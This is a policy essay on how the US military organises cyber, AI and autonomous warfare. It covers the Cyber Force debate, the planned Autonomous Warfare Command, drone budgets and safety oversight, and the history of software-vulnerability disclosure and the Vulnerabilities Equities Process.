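After the Pentagon's 2011 strategy, Denny (2013), an Air Force colonel, asked in *The Cyberspace Domain* whether cyberspace would get its own service, as land, sea and air had. He predicted that Washington's preference for gradual change would prevent this, at least for a while, and recommended asking again every ten years or so. He thought two developments might change the answer: the rise of career cyber officers to four-star rank, and a war in which cyber operations had a major impact on the United States.

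His prediction has held so far, but only barely. In August 2025 two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), helped set up a Commission on Cyber Force Generation. Its task was to recommend how to organise a new service, so its support for creating one was predictable. In its report of June 3, 2026, the commission proposed about 20,000 active-duty personnel, more than three times the number in Cyber Command's teams in 2018, plus 6,000 civilians and a few thousand members of the National Guard. All uniformed personnel would be commissioned or warrant officers. The commission put the initial budget at $10 billion to $11 billion.

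The case for the service draws heavily on the domain label. In the newsletter essay *Building America's Cyber Force*, Bernard quotes the commission's finding that cyber is the only domain without "a dedicated organizational unit for force generation", meaning a body that recruits, trains and equips. In the House, Ogles (2026) proposed a United States Cyber Force in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, whose first finding is that cyberspace is "a distinct operational domain". Kreuzer warned about this use of the label in 2021.

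Supporters also make an argument that doesn't depend on calling cyberspace a domain. FDD's *Establishing a Cyber Force* (2025), testimony to a committee of the National Academies, argues that the services fail to recruit, train, promote and keep talented people because each runs a personnel system designed for its own needs. It stresses that Cyber Command is not at fault. If that diagnosis is right, the Pentagon has a staffing problem, and a new service is one possible solution.

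Two former heads of Cyber Command disagree with the remedy. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former CYBERCOM Commanders Urge Caution on Push for New Military Cyber Service* reports that retired generals Timothy Haugh and Paul Nakasone told the same committee that a new service would take too long to build and might be top-heavy. They also expected confusion about who would defend the other services' networks. The Congressional Research Service lists a related objection that infantry divisions and fleets need cyber specialists at short notice and could be left waiting if those specialists moved to a separate branch. The Stimson Center's *Three Questions We Should Ask About an Independent US Cyber Force* asks why so many people treat the new service as inevitable.

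In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee rejected an amendment from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand that would have placed a Cyber Force under the Army. The vote was 14 to 13, with supporters in both parties, according to Legis1, a site that follows Congress. Congress had ordered a National Academies study of the question in the defence act for 2025, and one argument for waiting was that the study was unfinished. *Senate rejects Cyber Force push as debate over cyber structure continues* (Novelly, 2026) reports that the committee advanced separate provisions on Cyber Command's role and resources.

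The choice of the Army was contentious. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Push for Separate 'Cyber Force' Builds, but Questions Remain* reports the commission's warning that a small Cyber Force could struggle for attention beside a much larger Army. Some commission members added that the Army's culture had not absorbed cyber operators well.

The Pentagon has chosen a different fix, called Cybercom 2.0. The services will keep supplying cyber forces while Cyber Command gains more service-like authorities, according to an article in Lawfare, a national security law publication. The article argues that officials have presented Cybercom 2.0 and a Cyber Force as alternatives when the country could have both.

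### AI gets offices, drones get commands

Unlike cyberspace, AI in general has been assigned to staff offices, none of which has had a four-star commander or forces to deploy. The Pentagon opened the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018 to speed up the adoption of AI across the department. In 2022 it merged the center with the department's data and software offices to form the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026.

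The office nonetheless does more than advise. It builds targeting software with the commands that will use it, so it is already close to operations. *Military AI* identifies it as the organisation behind the Maven Smart System, software that helps commanders interpret surveillance data and find targets. Before the office was renamed, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Pentagon) announced in *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* that the office would lead one of the seven Pace-Setting Projects with several regional commands.

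Drones have followed the same path as cyber, but much faster. In 2023 the Biden administration started Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems. It grew into the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which the Pentagon placed inside Special Operations Command because that command can buy equipment quickly and work across the services. On April 29, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a House committee that he would soon announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare. *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reports that by June a Senate committee wanted a full combatant command, and that its version of the annual defence bill would put a four-star officer in charge.

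On September 30, Hegseth announced a full combatant command for autonomous warfare, five months after the promise of a subordinate one. Cyber Command, by contrast, spent about nine years as a subordinate command before its promotion.

| Stage | Cyberspace | Drones and autonomy | AI in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task force or staff office | Two bodies under Strategic Command, 2000s | Replicator, 2023, then the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group | Joint AI Center, 2018; Chief Digital and AI Office, 2022 |
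| Subordinate command | Cyber Command, 2009 | Hegseth promised one in April 2026 | None |
| Full combatant command | Congress authorised it in 2016; promotion in 2018 | AUTOWARCOM, planned for October 2027 | None |
| Separate service | Senate committee voted it down in June 2026 | None, but the new command would have service-like authorities | None |

Neither the United States nor NATO has designated autonomous warfare a domain, so its rapid rise counts against any theory that the designation has to come first. Cheap drones had already changed the war in Ukraine, which gave Hegseth a stronger argument than a domain designation would have.

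### What AUTOWARCOM would be

The Autonomous Warfare Command, or AUTOWARCOM, has been announced but does not exist yet. Its purpose is to "scale autonomous and robotic capabilities across the joint force", according to the announcement as quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). It would be a functional command rather than a regional one. Reuters' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026) reports that the military has 11 combatant commands and last created one in 2019, when it revived Space Command.

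The command would have service-like authorities from the start. Hegseth has not published a list of them, but he said the Pentagon would "fuse procurement with operations at scale". According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), Hegseth wants the command in place by October 1, 2027, and the department will ask Congress for the necessary legislation. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) points out that the command's start-up money depends on a separate bill that may not pass.

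An interim team called Project Agincourt will do the preparatory work and try out what Hegseth calls "warfighting acquisition", in which soldiers and entrepreneurs improve equipment together in short cycles and frontline units have more say over purchases. Its two leaders are Owen West, the director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which connects the Pentagon with technology companies, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL. West will handle strategic risk, resources and scale, while Strasiser will concentrate on how the equipment works in combat.

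Hegseth is also phasing in new military job specialties in each military department so that people can make a career of autonomous warfare. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that every service will also set up a component command. The Army's vice chief of staff was told in a memo dated October 1 to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, according to *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026).

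The plan could still change a great deal. In *Reshaping Defense*, Cancian (2026) expects all of Hegseth's recent initiatives to face a long process. The name may also cause confusion, because U.S. Southern Command announced a smaller Autonomous Warfare Command in April, which supports operations in Latin America and the Caribbean (*Southcom establishes Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

AUTOWARCOM covers drones, robots and the autonomy that runs them, rather than AI in general. It would have no obvious authority over a language model that summarises intelligence reports or a program that predicts engine failures. Autonomous warfare and other military AI overlap in targeting, where a system from the Super Intelligence Office might propose a target and a drone from another organisation might then attack it. If the drone's software misinterprets the first system's confidence estimate, the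 pair could hit the wrong building even though each passed its own tests, so someone has to be responsible for testing them together.

### Project Meridian

In the same speech Hegseth launched Project Meridian, a study of future warfare. Vincent reports that it is meant to identify the domains the US military must conquer and the technologies it must master quickly. Newsroom America's *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026), which relays the Pentagon's account, mentions the technologies but not the domains, so new domains may be a minor part of the work. The study has 120 days, which would end in late January 2027 if counted from the speech. It will produce a public report with a classified annex.

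Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is overseeing the project. Its three co-directors are Elon Musk, whose companies build rockets and AI; Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the drone and weapons maker Anduril; and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House of Representatives. When the Joint Chiefs added cyberspace to their list of domains in 2004, its strongest advocates were officers who hoped to command in it. This time, two of the three people formally invited to name domains run companies that sell to the Pentagon. Their advice could still be right, but a recommendation to treat AI or autonomy as a domain would need support from people with less to gain.

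### The case for a single commander

On June 29, 2026, three months before the speech, Hegseth put one official in charge of most of the Pentagon's drones. The reasons given in his memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), are that adversaries together build millions of unmanned systems a year, that the United States has been slow to field its own, and that programmes were scattered across the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a counter-drone task force and the individual services. The memorandum calls for a "single joint integrator" to bring them together.

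Safety is a good argument for this, as well as speed. If five organisations buy similar drones, a software fault that one discovers may stay in the other four fleets. A single manager can set one standard and stop every affected purchase on the same day. It is also easier to hold one person to account than a chain of officials who each believed somebody else had checked. Delay can also be dangerous, since a unit waiting for an approved drone may improvise with a worse one.

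It is normal for a buyer to judge safety, as the Navy does with its destroyers. But the commander who uses a destroyer in a war reports to someone else and can complain if it doesn't work, so the Navy and the commander can each embarrass the other.

### Who can say no in cyberspace

The dual hat removes one such disagreement. Suppose NSA analysts have spent a year secretly reading messages on a foreign military network, and Cyber Command now wants to shut the network down. The attack would expose the intrusion and end the spying. If different people led the two organisations, either could object and the secretary of defense would have to choose. Under the dual hat, one officer weighs both interests and can settle the matter before anyone more senior learns of it. The president and the secretary can overrule that officer, but only on questions that reach them.

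Defenders of the arrangement see this as its main advantage. Two agencies arguing over access to a network can miss the chance to act, and an officer who answers for both has to care about what each one loses. It works well if the officer is fair-minded, but less well if one mission brings more praise than the other.

Service-like authorities remove another disagreement. If the Army sends Cyber Command a poorly trained team, the commander has good reason to report it. A commander who designed the training has much less reason to, because the failure is partly their own. Bernard argues that Cyber Command now both prepares and uses its forces, which he calls the arrangement that Congress passed Goldwater–Nichols to prevent. The problem before 1986 was slightly different, because the services were holding on to operations, whereas Cyber Command is a joint command taking over the services' work.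 But in the effect he describes, a commander still ends up evaluating their own work.

A separate Cyber Force would be the fullest form of domain framing, but it would restore the split between those who prepare cyber forces and those who use them. A stronger Cyber Command, the compromise many opponents of a separate service prefer, weakens that split. Anyone worried about unchecked power in a military domain should therefore consider which jobs a new institution combines, as well as its size.

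### Who can say no to a drone

Under the June memorandum, the portfolio manager for unmanned systems is responsible for small and medium aerial drones, robot boats and ground vehicles, and for the AI and swarming software that controls unmanned systems, but not for the largest existing programmes. The manager approves purchases, directs budgets and sets technical standards. The same manager also sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests and decides when a system is ready for mass production.

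If an attack drone's software sometimes mistook farm trucks for military ones, the manager's office would have written the safety standard, supervised the test and decided whether the error rate was acceptable. It could classify the results. Army leaders with doubts about the drone would have to coordinate with the manager before discussing it with Congress. Some of the specialists working on the problem might be on loan from other organisations, and the manager would contribute to their performance reviews.

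The memorandum gives the manager the power to halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows. But it also tells the rest of the department that "speed of execution is paramount". An official whose success depends on delivering drones quickly has an incentive not to halt one, particularly over a fault that may never appear in combat.

Several other people could object. The deputy secretary of defense, to whom the manager reports, chairs a board that includes the heads of the military departments and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The deputy can also give someone else the decision on a particular drone. The department's policy chief still leads on rules for autonomous weapons but must consult the manager. The general counsel supervises the manager's lawyers, which gives them some protection if their advice is unwelcome. The memorandum does not mention the Pentagon's independent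 weapons-testing office.

Everyone named in the memorandum works for the secretary who ordered the faster pace, so these checks are most likely to work when a problem is obvious and the secretary would want to hear about it. They offer less protection against a risk that the secretary has decided to accept or that seems too small to report to superiors.

The June arrangement still leaves the decision to use the drone with a regional commander, because the manager's authority to draw on other organisations does not extend to "the operational employment of military forces". AUTOWARCOM could end this separation between manager and commander. Newsroom America reports that Hegseth has put West and Strasiser in charge of the portfolio manager's office, which will also lead Project Agincourt. The people who buy the drones and set their safety standards are therefore designing the command.

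How much this matters depends on what the command does. Reuters describes it as building and providing capabilities for the rest of the military. If it only supplies drones, regional commanders can still refuse bad ones. If it also sends its own units into combat, a single four-star officer could buy a weapon, declare it safe and order its use. Hegseth's promise to combine procurement with operations suggests it will do both, but nobody outside the Pentagon can be sure until a bill is published.

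One response is to set some limits that the secretary cannot change. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, and argues that this would also protect military effectiveness. Such a rule would bind whoever ran the programme. But it would not catch the mistakes of the drone that confuses trucks if a tired operator approved every target the software proposed.

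Congress could address that case more directly in the law that AUTOWARCOM needs. The law could let the command buy drones and train their operators but leave safety certification to an outside official, who would have a separate budget and a duty to report disagreements to the armed services committees. The commander would keep nearly all the speed that Hegseth wants but would have to persuade that official before fielding a system with a known fault.

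## Budgets: how a domain acquires its own money

AUTOWARCOM needs both a law and money from Congress. By early December 2026 it had neither, and the bill that was supposed to fund its first steps looked very unlikely to pass. The budgets that officials now defend every year for cyberspace and space took years to build, but the Pentagon tried to establish one for autonomous warfare in a single request.

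### How an activity gets its own line

Congress funds the Pentagon through thousands of budget lines, each with a name, an amount and an office that has to justify it. The armed services committees authorise programmes and set policy for them, and the appropriations committees provide the money. A new activity is usually funded at first from a line meant for something else. If an air base pays for its network defenders and its fuel from the same account, it will have less money for the defenders in a year when fuel is expensive.

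Once the activity has its own budget line, each year's negotiations start from last year's figure, and officials mostly argue about the change. Someone has to defend the line to Congress every spring. Committee staff learn the subject, and companies hire people expecting orders, then lobby to keep them coming. Inside Government Contracts wrote in May that a permanent command for autonomous warfare would give demand a "durable organizational home", which suggested that the Pentagon's huge request was more than a one-time spike.

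Special Operations Command is the main exception to the rule that the services do the buying. In the 1980s Congress gave the command its own budget category and the power to buy equipment that only its forces need. Special operations forces got this budget, and their own command, without being labeled a domain. Cyber Command has also gained more control over its money. A law passed in late 2015 let it spend up to $75 million a year on its own purchases, and since 2024 it has controlled the budget for its teams.

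### New money and moved money

A new budget can contain much less new money than it appears to. Congress gave the Space Force $40 million for fiscal 2020, its first year. For fiscal 2021 the Pentagon asked for $15.4 billion, nearly 400 times as much, but most of this was for satellite and launch programmes that the Air Force had moved into the new service's accounts.

The Space Force's later requests rose to $17.4 billion for 2022, $24.5 billion for 2023 and about $30 billion for 2024. Some of the increase was again transferred money, because the service took over satellite communications work from the Army and Navy and, in October 2022, absorbed the Space Development Agency, which builds networks of small satellites. By 2024 the large transfers were over, and the growth was mostly new money. The request fell to $29.4 billion for 2025, then rose to about $40 billion for 2026, of which roughly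 $14 billion was to come from a one-time bill. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested $59.7 billion to develop and buy space systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. That figure is not directly comparable with the Space Force requests, because it covers the whole department and excludes salaries and operations.

The Pentagon requested $4.7 billion for cyberspace in fiscal 2014, $9.6 billion in 2020 and $14.5 billion in 2025. These totals include ordinary network security, which made up more than half of the 2021 request. The Pentagon would have had to protect its computers whether or not it called cyberspace a domain, so the tripling overstates how much cyberspace gained from becoming one. The totals also do not show how much existing security work officials reclassified as cyber.

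The fiscal 2026 budget request included a separate heading for drones and autonomy, at $13.4 billion. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the drone organisation inside Special Operations Command, received $225.9 million that year. For fiscal 2027 the administration requested $54.6 billion for DAWG, an increase of 24,070 percent according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

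Most of this money was clearly new, unlike the money in the Space Force's first big budget. Executive Gov, a trade publication, reports that the request for all drone and counter-drone technology came to more than $74 billion, triple the 2026 level. That implies an increase of about $49 billion, from about $25 billion in 2026. DAWG's own increase was larger, at about $54 billion. If all of DAWG's money counts towards the $74 billion, several billion dollars of its increase would have replaced spending elsewhere in the Pentagon, though that amount could be smaller because both totals are rounded.

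### What the 2027 request would buy

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, breaks down $53.6 billion of the request:

| Purpose | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Moving supplies where an enemy can attack them | 13.5 |
| Collaborative autonomy, which lets machines work together | 4.5 |
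| Institutional systems and personnel | 4.3 |

Just over half of the money would go to counter-drone defences and logistics. Collaborative autonomy, the part closest to AI research, would get about 8 percent. The Pentagon separately requested $29.5 billion for an AI initiative called the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal.

The $53.6 billion and the roughly $50 billion that Hegseth asked for at an Army convention in October are probably the same money. Breaking Defense and the Congressional Research Service both place the $53.6 billion in the special bill that Hegseth was promoting. Oliverio treats the two figures as separate, but adding them would nearly double the request.

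### Why the Pentagon bet on reconciliation

That special bill is a reconciliation bill. Most legislation needs 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. The administration wanted $350 billion for defence this way, on top of about $1.15 trillion through the regular process. It requested $1 billion for DAWG in the regular budget and $53.6 billion through reconciliation. It requested all of the money for the Artificial Intelligence Arsenal through reconciliation.

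The White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline* (2026) gives the political reason, which was to stop Democrats from demanding more civilian spending in exchange for their votes. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave reporters practical reasons: reconciliation money comes with more freedom over when to spend it, and it suits one-time increases and fast-changing technology.

The Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee disagreed strongly. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, it argued that progress on drones and other priorities needs steady annual increases and that "one-time infusions of cash alone" will not produce it. When Congress misses its deadline for a new budget, it usually passes a stopgap that keeps annual programmes running but does not extend reconciliation money. The Pentagon had also been slow to use earlier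 reconciliation money. Almost a year after Congress passed the 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had committed only half of the law's defence funds to specific contracts and other obligations.

Reconciliation also weakens oversight. For a regular appropriations act, committees publish a report that ties each sum to a budget line. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2025 law had no such report, and that the armed services committees, not the appropriators, write the defence part of a reconciliation bill. A member of Congress could set aside $500 million of DAWG's budget for testing in either kind of bill, but under reconciliation would find it much harder to check whether the Pentagon had spent the money on tests.

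A May commentary in Defense One (2026) argued that the Pentagon was now funding autonomous warfare "like a permanent branch" of the armed forces. The request was large enough to fit that description, but a permanent branch has to pay its people every year, and in October Hegseth described the money as a one-time investment.

### What happened to the bill

The bill's passage was in doubt well before the midterm elections. In June, Defense Daily reported that Mitch McConnell and another senior Republican on the Senate Appropriations Committee opposed it. In July, House Republicans proposed a much smaller version, with $60 billion for defence, and the House adopted the budget resolution for that version by two votes. The Senate did not vote on a budget resolution before the elections, according to Mesa (2026), in *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"*.

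Timing helps explain why AUTOWARCOM's start-up money depended on this bill, whose passage was already in doubt when Myers wrote about it in late October. The Pentagon sent Congress its 2027 request in April, five months before Hegseth announced the command, so the regular budget could hardly have included a line for it. Reconciliation was the only large source of money still available.

Democrats then won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, which leaves Republicans only a few weeks to pass a bill on their own. *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown* (McDougall, 2026) described such a bill as "likely off the table" and reported that the presumed next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking of capping defence spending at $1 trillion. Trump urged Senate Republicans on November 12 to pass the full $350 billion immediately. Hegseth had made the same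 appeal that week (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*), while some Pentagon officials were reportedly working with committees on a smaller budget.

The committee's current Republican chair, Mike Rogers, was blunter, saying a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026). Rogers thought any surviving version would have to focus on filling the gap that operations in Venezuela and Iran had left in the defence budget. That would leave little for a new drone command.

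### Who got rescued

In November the Senate Appropriations Committee moved nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation request into its regular bill. Its summary, *Defense, 2027*, shows that the committee treated some of the Pentagon's priorities differently from others.

| Programme | Requested through reconciliation | Moved into the regular bill | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multiyear munitions contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
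| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | $9.4 billion | 54% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3 billion | 6% |

Makers of established missiles have factories, workers in many states and customers in every service, while DAWG has existed for little more than a year. This difference fits the idea that established sponsors protect budgets, but the war with Iran is at least as good an explanation, since it used up munitions that the Pentagon urgently needed to replace. It is also easier to add $40 billion to a missile programme with working production lines than to a group that spent $226 million the year before.

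The extra $3 billion would bring DAWG to about $4 billion. The appropriators spread their additional drone and counter-drone money across the military services to keep drones a priority for the whole force, which is nearly the opposite of giving autonomous warfare its own budget. The House Appropriations Committee offered only the $1 billion in the regular request, and the two chambers still had to agree. Even $1 billion is more than four times what DAWG had in 2026, though it is far below the $54.6 billion requested.

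DAWG's budget also gives Congress leverage over the Pentagon. The Congressional Research Service describes a provision in the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill that would restrict the group's funds, along with Hegseth's travel budget, until the Pentagon delivered reports required by earlier laws. This kind of pressure relies on a distinct budget line and would be difficult to apply to an activity funded through forty accounts.

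Project Agincourt, the team preparing AUTOWARCOM, has continued its work. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that on November 30 the team's two leaders set deadlines to consult Congress about the command's powers by the end of December and to send Trump a nominee for commander by January 7. If Congress does not legislate, they wrote, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". None of the milestones Vincent lists concerns money, and the secretary cannot create an appropriation by delegating authorities.

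Hegseth could shift limited sums between accounts or build the command around DAWG's existing budget. *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that in June Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, suggested giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding if the reconciliation bill failed. The owners of those weapons also have sponsors and contractors, and would fight the cuts. The command's target date, October 1, 2027, is the first day of fiscal 2028, so its first regular budget will go before a Congress that Democrats control.

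### How much goes to safety

Spending on safety is far harder to find. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and security flaws and works with companies on standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, for which Congress allowed up to $10 million in fiscal 2024.

If CAISI still has $10 million, all of it counts as safety spending, and all of DAWG's money counts as capability spending, then the ratio of capability to safety spending in fiscal 2026 was $226 million to $10 million, or about 23 to 1. In 2027 it would be 100 to 1 with the House's $1 billion for DAWG and about 400 to 1 with the Senate's $4 billion. The full request would have made it 5,460 to 1. If CAISI's budget has instead grown fivefold since 2024, the 2027 ratios would be a fifth as large, and the lowest would still be 20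 to 1.

The ratio compares two organisations, and is a weaker guide to the government as a whole. Part of DAWG's budget pays for tests. Hurst said its staff were working alongside companies, "testing different systems" and giving them feedback. The Pentagon funds this from an account called research, development, test and evaluation, so the same budget line can cover both building a drone's software and checking it. Oliverio's breakdown has no separate category for testing or safety, but each of its five purposes could include some of that work. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, told a conference in September that all of its systems are classified, so an outside estimate of its testing budget would be close to guesswork.

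CAISI's side of the ratio is imprecise too, because some of its standards work helps companies sell AI. The ratio also leaves out safety research by universities and AI companies, and most of what the Pentagon spends on AI outside DAWG.

### Starving safety work, or paying for it

On a pessimistic reading, a domain budget steers money to whatever its sponsor has to deliver. DAWG's success depends on fielding drones, and nobody in its chain of command is denied promotion for testing too little. The Brennan Center, a policy institute critical of the administration's approach, reports that the Pentagon has sharply curtailed its department-wide testing of major weapons and its work on civilian harm. The Pentagon estimates that its 2025 cuts to the independent testing office save more than $300 million a year, which is more than DAWG's 2026 budget.

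A shortage of money can hurt safety too. Marks worried about cuts to his efforts to give drones common standards, controls and training, according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). He had recently visited a special forces unit in Alabama that was using six to eight systems in an exercise, each requiring different skills. An operator who switches between eight sets of controls will make more mistakes than one who knows two well. If DAWG gets $1 billion and has promised Congress a large number of drones, standardisation would be easy to postpone.

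On the optimistic reading, military budgets are so large that even a small share buys a lot of testing. One percent of DAWG's smallest likely budget for 2027 is $10 million, as much as Congress allowed for the whole AI Safety Institute in 2024. One percent of the full request would have been $546 million. The Pentagon also owns test ranges where engineers can jam a drone's radio link or fly a hundred drones at once, and no civilian AI agency has anything similar. Some of the results can also help people outside the military. The Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded work on protecting machine-learning systems from inputs designed to fool them, and released its testing tools to the public.

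However, military testing would mostly address military questions, such as whether a drone can tell a tank from a tractor in fog. These overlap only partly with CAISI's questions about frontier models, such as whether one could help an amateur make a weapon. A large drone-testing budget would therefore be a poor substitute for CAISI.

DAWG also probably doesn't take money directly from CAISI. Different subcommittees write the separate appropriations bills that fund them, so if Congress cut DAWG, CAISI would not automatically get more money. They do compete to some extent within the whole budget, since the White House paired its defence increase with a 10 percent cut to other spending. Inside the Pentagon, buying and testing compete directly, because a programme manager with a fixed sum who buys more drones has less left to test the ones already bought.

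If Congress gave AUTOWARCOM an outside safety official, a separate budget line for that official's tests would reduce this competition and let Congress see when the testing money fell.

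## Secrecy in cyberspace: the dispute over disclosing software flaws

The Pentagon classifies all of DAWG's systems, which hides their weaknesses from enemies but also from most of the people who could fix them. Cyber forces have faced a worse trade-off for much longer, because the weaknesses they keep secret are often in software their own country also uses.

Suppose an analyst at the NSA finds an error in Windows that lets an outsider run commands on a computer over a network. The error is called a zero-day vulnerability because Microsoft doesn't know about it and has no fix. If the NSA keeps quiet, it can write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, and use it to read a foreign defence ministry's files. If it tells Microsoft, the company can release a patch, and the exploit will stop working on every computer that installs the patch. The NSA cannot protect American hospitals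 while leaving the ministry exposed, because both run the same version of Windows.

Ordinary weapons rarely create this problem. An army that finds a weak spot in the armour of an enemy's tanks can keep it secret without endangering its own tanks, unless both sides use the same model. Both sides usually do use the same software, so keeping a flaw secret leaves a country's own systems at risk too.

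### An argument among civilians

In the early 1990s, researchers who found flaws usually reported them privately, either to the software's maker or to the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house at Carnegie Mellon University that opened in 1988. Some makers then did nothing for months. Their customers didn't know about the flaws, so they couldn't complain.

From 1993, subscribers to a mailing list called Bugtraq practiced full disclosure, publishing software flaws for anyone to read, often with working attack code. They argued that companies fixed flaws only when embarrassed, and that an administrator who knew about a flaw could at least switch off the vulnerable program. Companies replied that publication armed criminals before a fix existed. In 2001 a Microsoft security manager called full disclosure "information anarchy".

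Most of the industry eventually settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and publishes it once a patch is ready or a deadline has passed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014.

A few people doubted that finding flaws was worth the trouble. Eric Rescorla (2005), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, suspected that the long-term benefit was small. If a program has so many flaws that removing one barely reduces the supply, and nobody else was likely to find the same one, then announcing it mostly helps attackers target people who haven't installed the patch. Andy Ozment, then at Cambridge, answered with data. Microsoft had credited more than one finder for just under 8 percent of the flaws in its bulletins from 2002 to 2004, so different people did sometimes find the same flaw.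 Reports of flaws in the older code of OpenBSD, an operating system, were also becoming less frequent, which suggested that the supply could be exhausted.

All sides in the dispute were arguing about how to protect users, so they had less reason to consider someone who found a flaw and wanted it to stay unfixed but was not a criminal.

### Governments as customers

Someone who finds a software flaw can sell the information and still have it. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) observe in *Taking Stock*, a Harvard Belfer Center study, that malicious buyers will almost always pay more than the software's maker, sometimes much more.

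Governments also pay well for software flaws. In the mid-2000s Charlie Miller, a former NSA employee, sold a flaw in a Linux program to a US government agency for $50,000. A leaked budget showed that the NSA had set aside about $25 million to buy flaws in 2013. In 2016 Apple offered up to $200,000 for reports of flaws in its products, while Zerodium, a broker with government customers, advertised $1.5 million for a way to take over an iPhone remotely. Researchers who sell to a broker generally also promise not to tell Apple about the flaw.

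Armed forces add to this demand because exploits stop working over time. An update can disable a cyber weapon by removing the flaw it uses, even if the software's maker never knew about it. Mobile phones receive minor updates every 20 days on average, and industrial control systems every 178 days. Commanders therefore need spares if they want a weapon to work on a date that nobody can predict. RAND estimated that JCW, a military cyber weapon programme, would cost roughly $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five weapons working, or $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year with exactly five.

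### The origins of the VEP

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a zero-day vulnerability or keep it secret. In Washington, "equities" means the interests different agencies have in a decision.

The process goes back to a secret cybersecurity directive that President George W. Bush signed in January 2008. The directive led to a 2010 policy, the U.S. government's *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), which became public in redacted form after a lawsuit. The policy covered flaws that government employees or contractors discovered and those that companies or allies reported to the government. Agencies could not tell anyone outside the process about a flaw until the process was complete.

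The policy covered only newly discovered flaws. Agencies could volunteer older ones, and were expected to if a flaw seemed especially dangerous, but could otherwise keep them. The NSA's defensive branch, the Information Assurance Directorate, ran the secretariat and was instructed to stay neutral.

For about three years, agencies largely ignored the procedure. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said in Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that only the NSA was reviewing flaws during this period, and that it did so internally, without bringing cases to the National Security Council.

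The government revealed the process in April 2014 because of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, which then supported as much as two thirds of web traffic. Heartbleed let outsiders read fragments of a server's memory, which could include passwords. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied this and said the government had a process "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities".

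Daniel explained the policy in a White House blog post on April 28. He wrote that neither building a huge stockpile of secret flaws nor completely giving up their use would serve national security. He wanted an agency to answer several questions before it kept a flaw secret, including how widely people used the vulnerable system, how much harm an enemy could do, whether the United States would notice someone else using the flaw, and whether there was another way to get the intelligence. He also asked whether the agency could use the flaw for a short time and then disclose it. That option suits an agency with one urgent target, but it leaves everyone else exposed until the agency has finished.

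### From discovery to decision

In November 2017, the first Trump administration published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government*. It made disclosing a software flaw the default unless there was a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security.

An agency that finds a flaw sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosure or secrecy. According to Zero Day, the secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how each choice would affect their work. Experts discuss the case, and if the agencies cannot agree, the board votes. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency that found the flaw has seven business days to tell the software's maker. If it chooses secrecy, it reconsiders the decision every year. When the government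 learns that criminals or a foreign state are already using the flaw, the agencies have one business day to decide again. The board can also limit how the government uses a flaw or warn only selected organisations.

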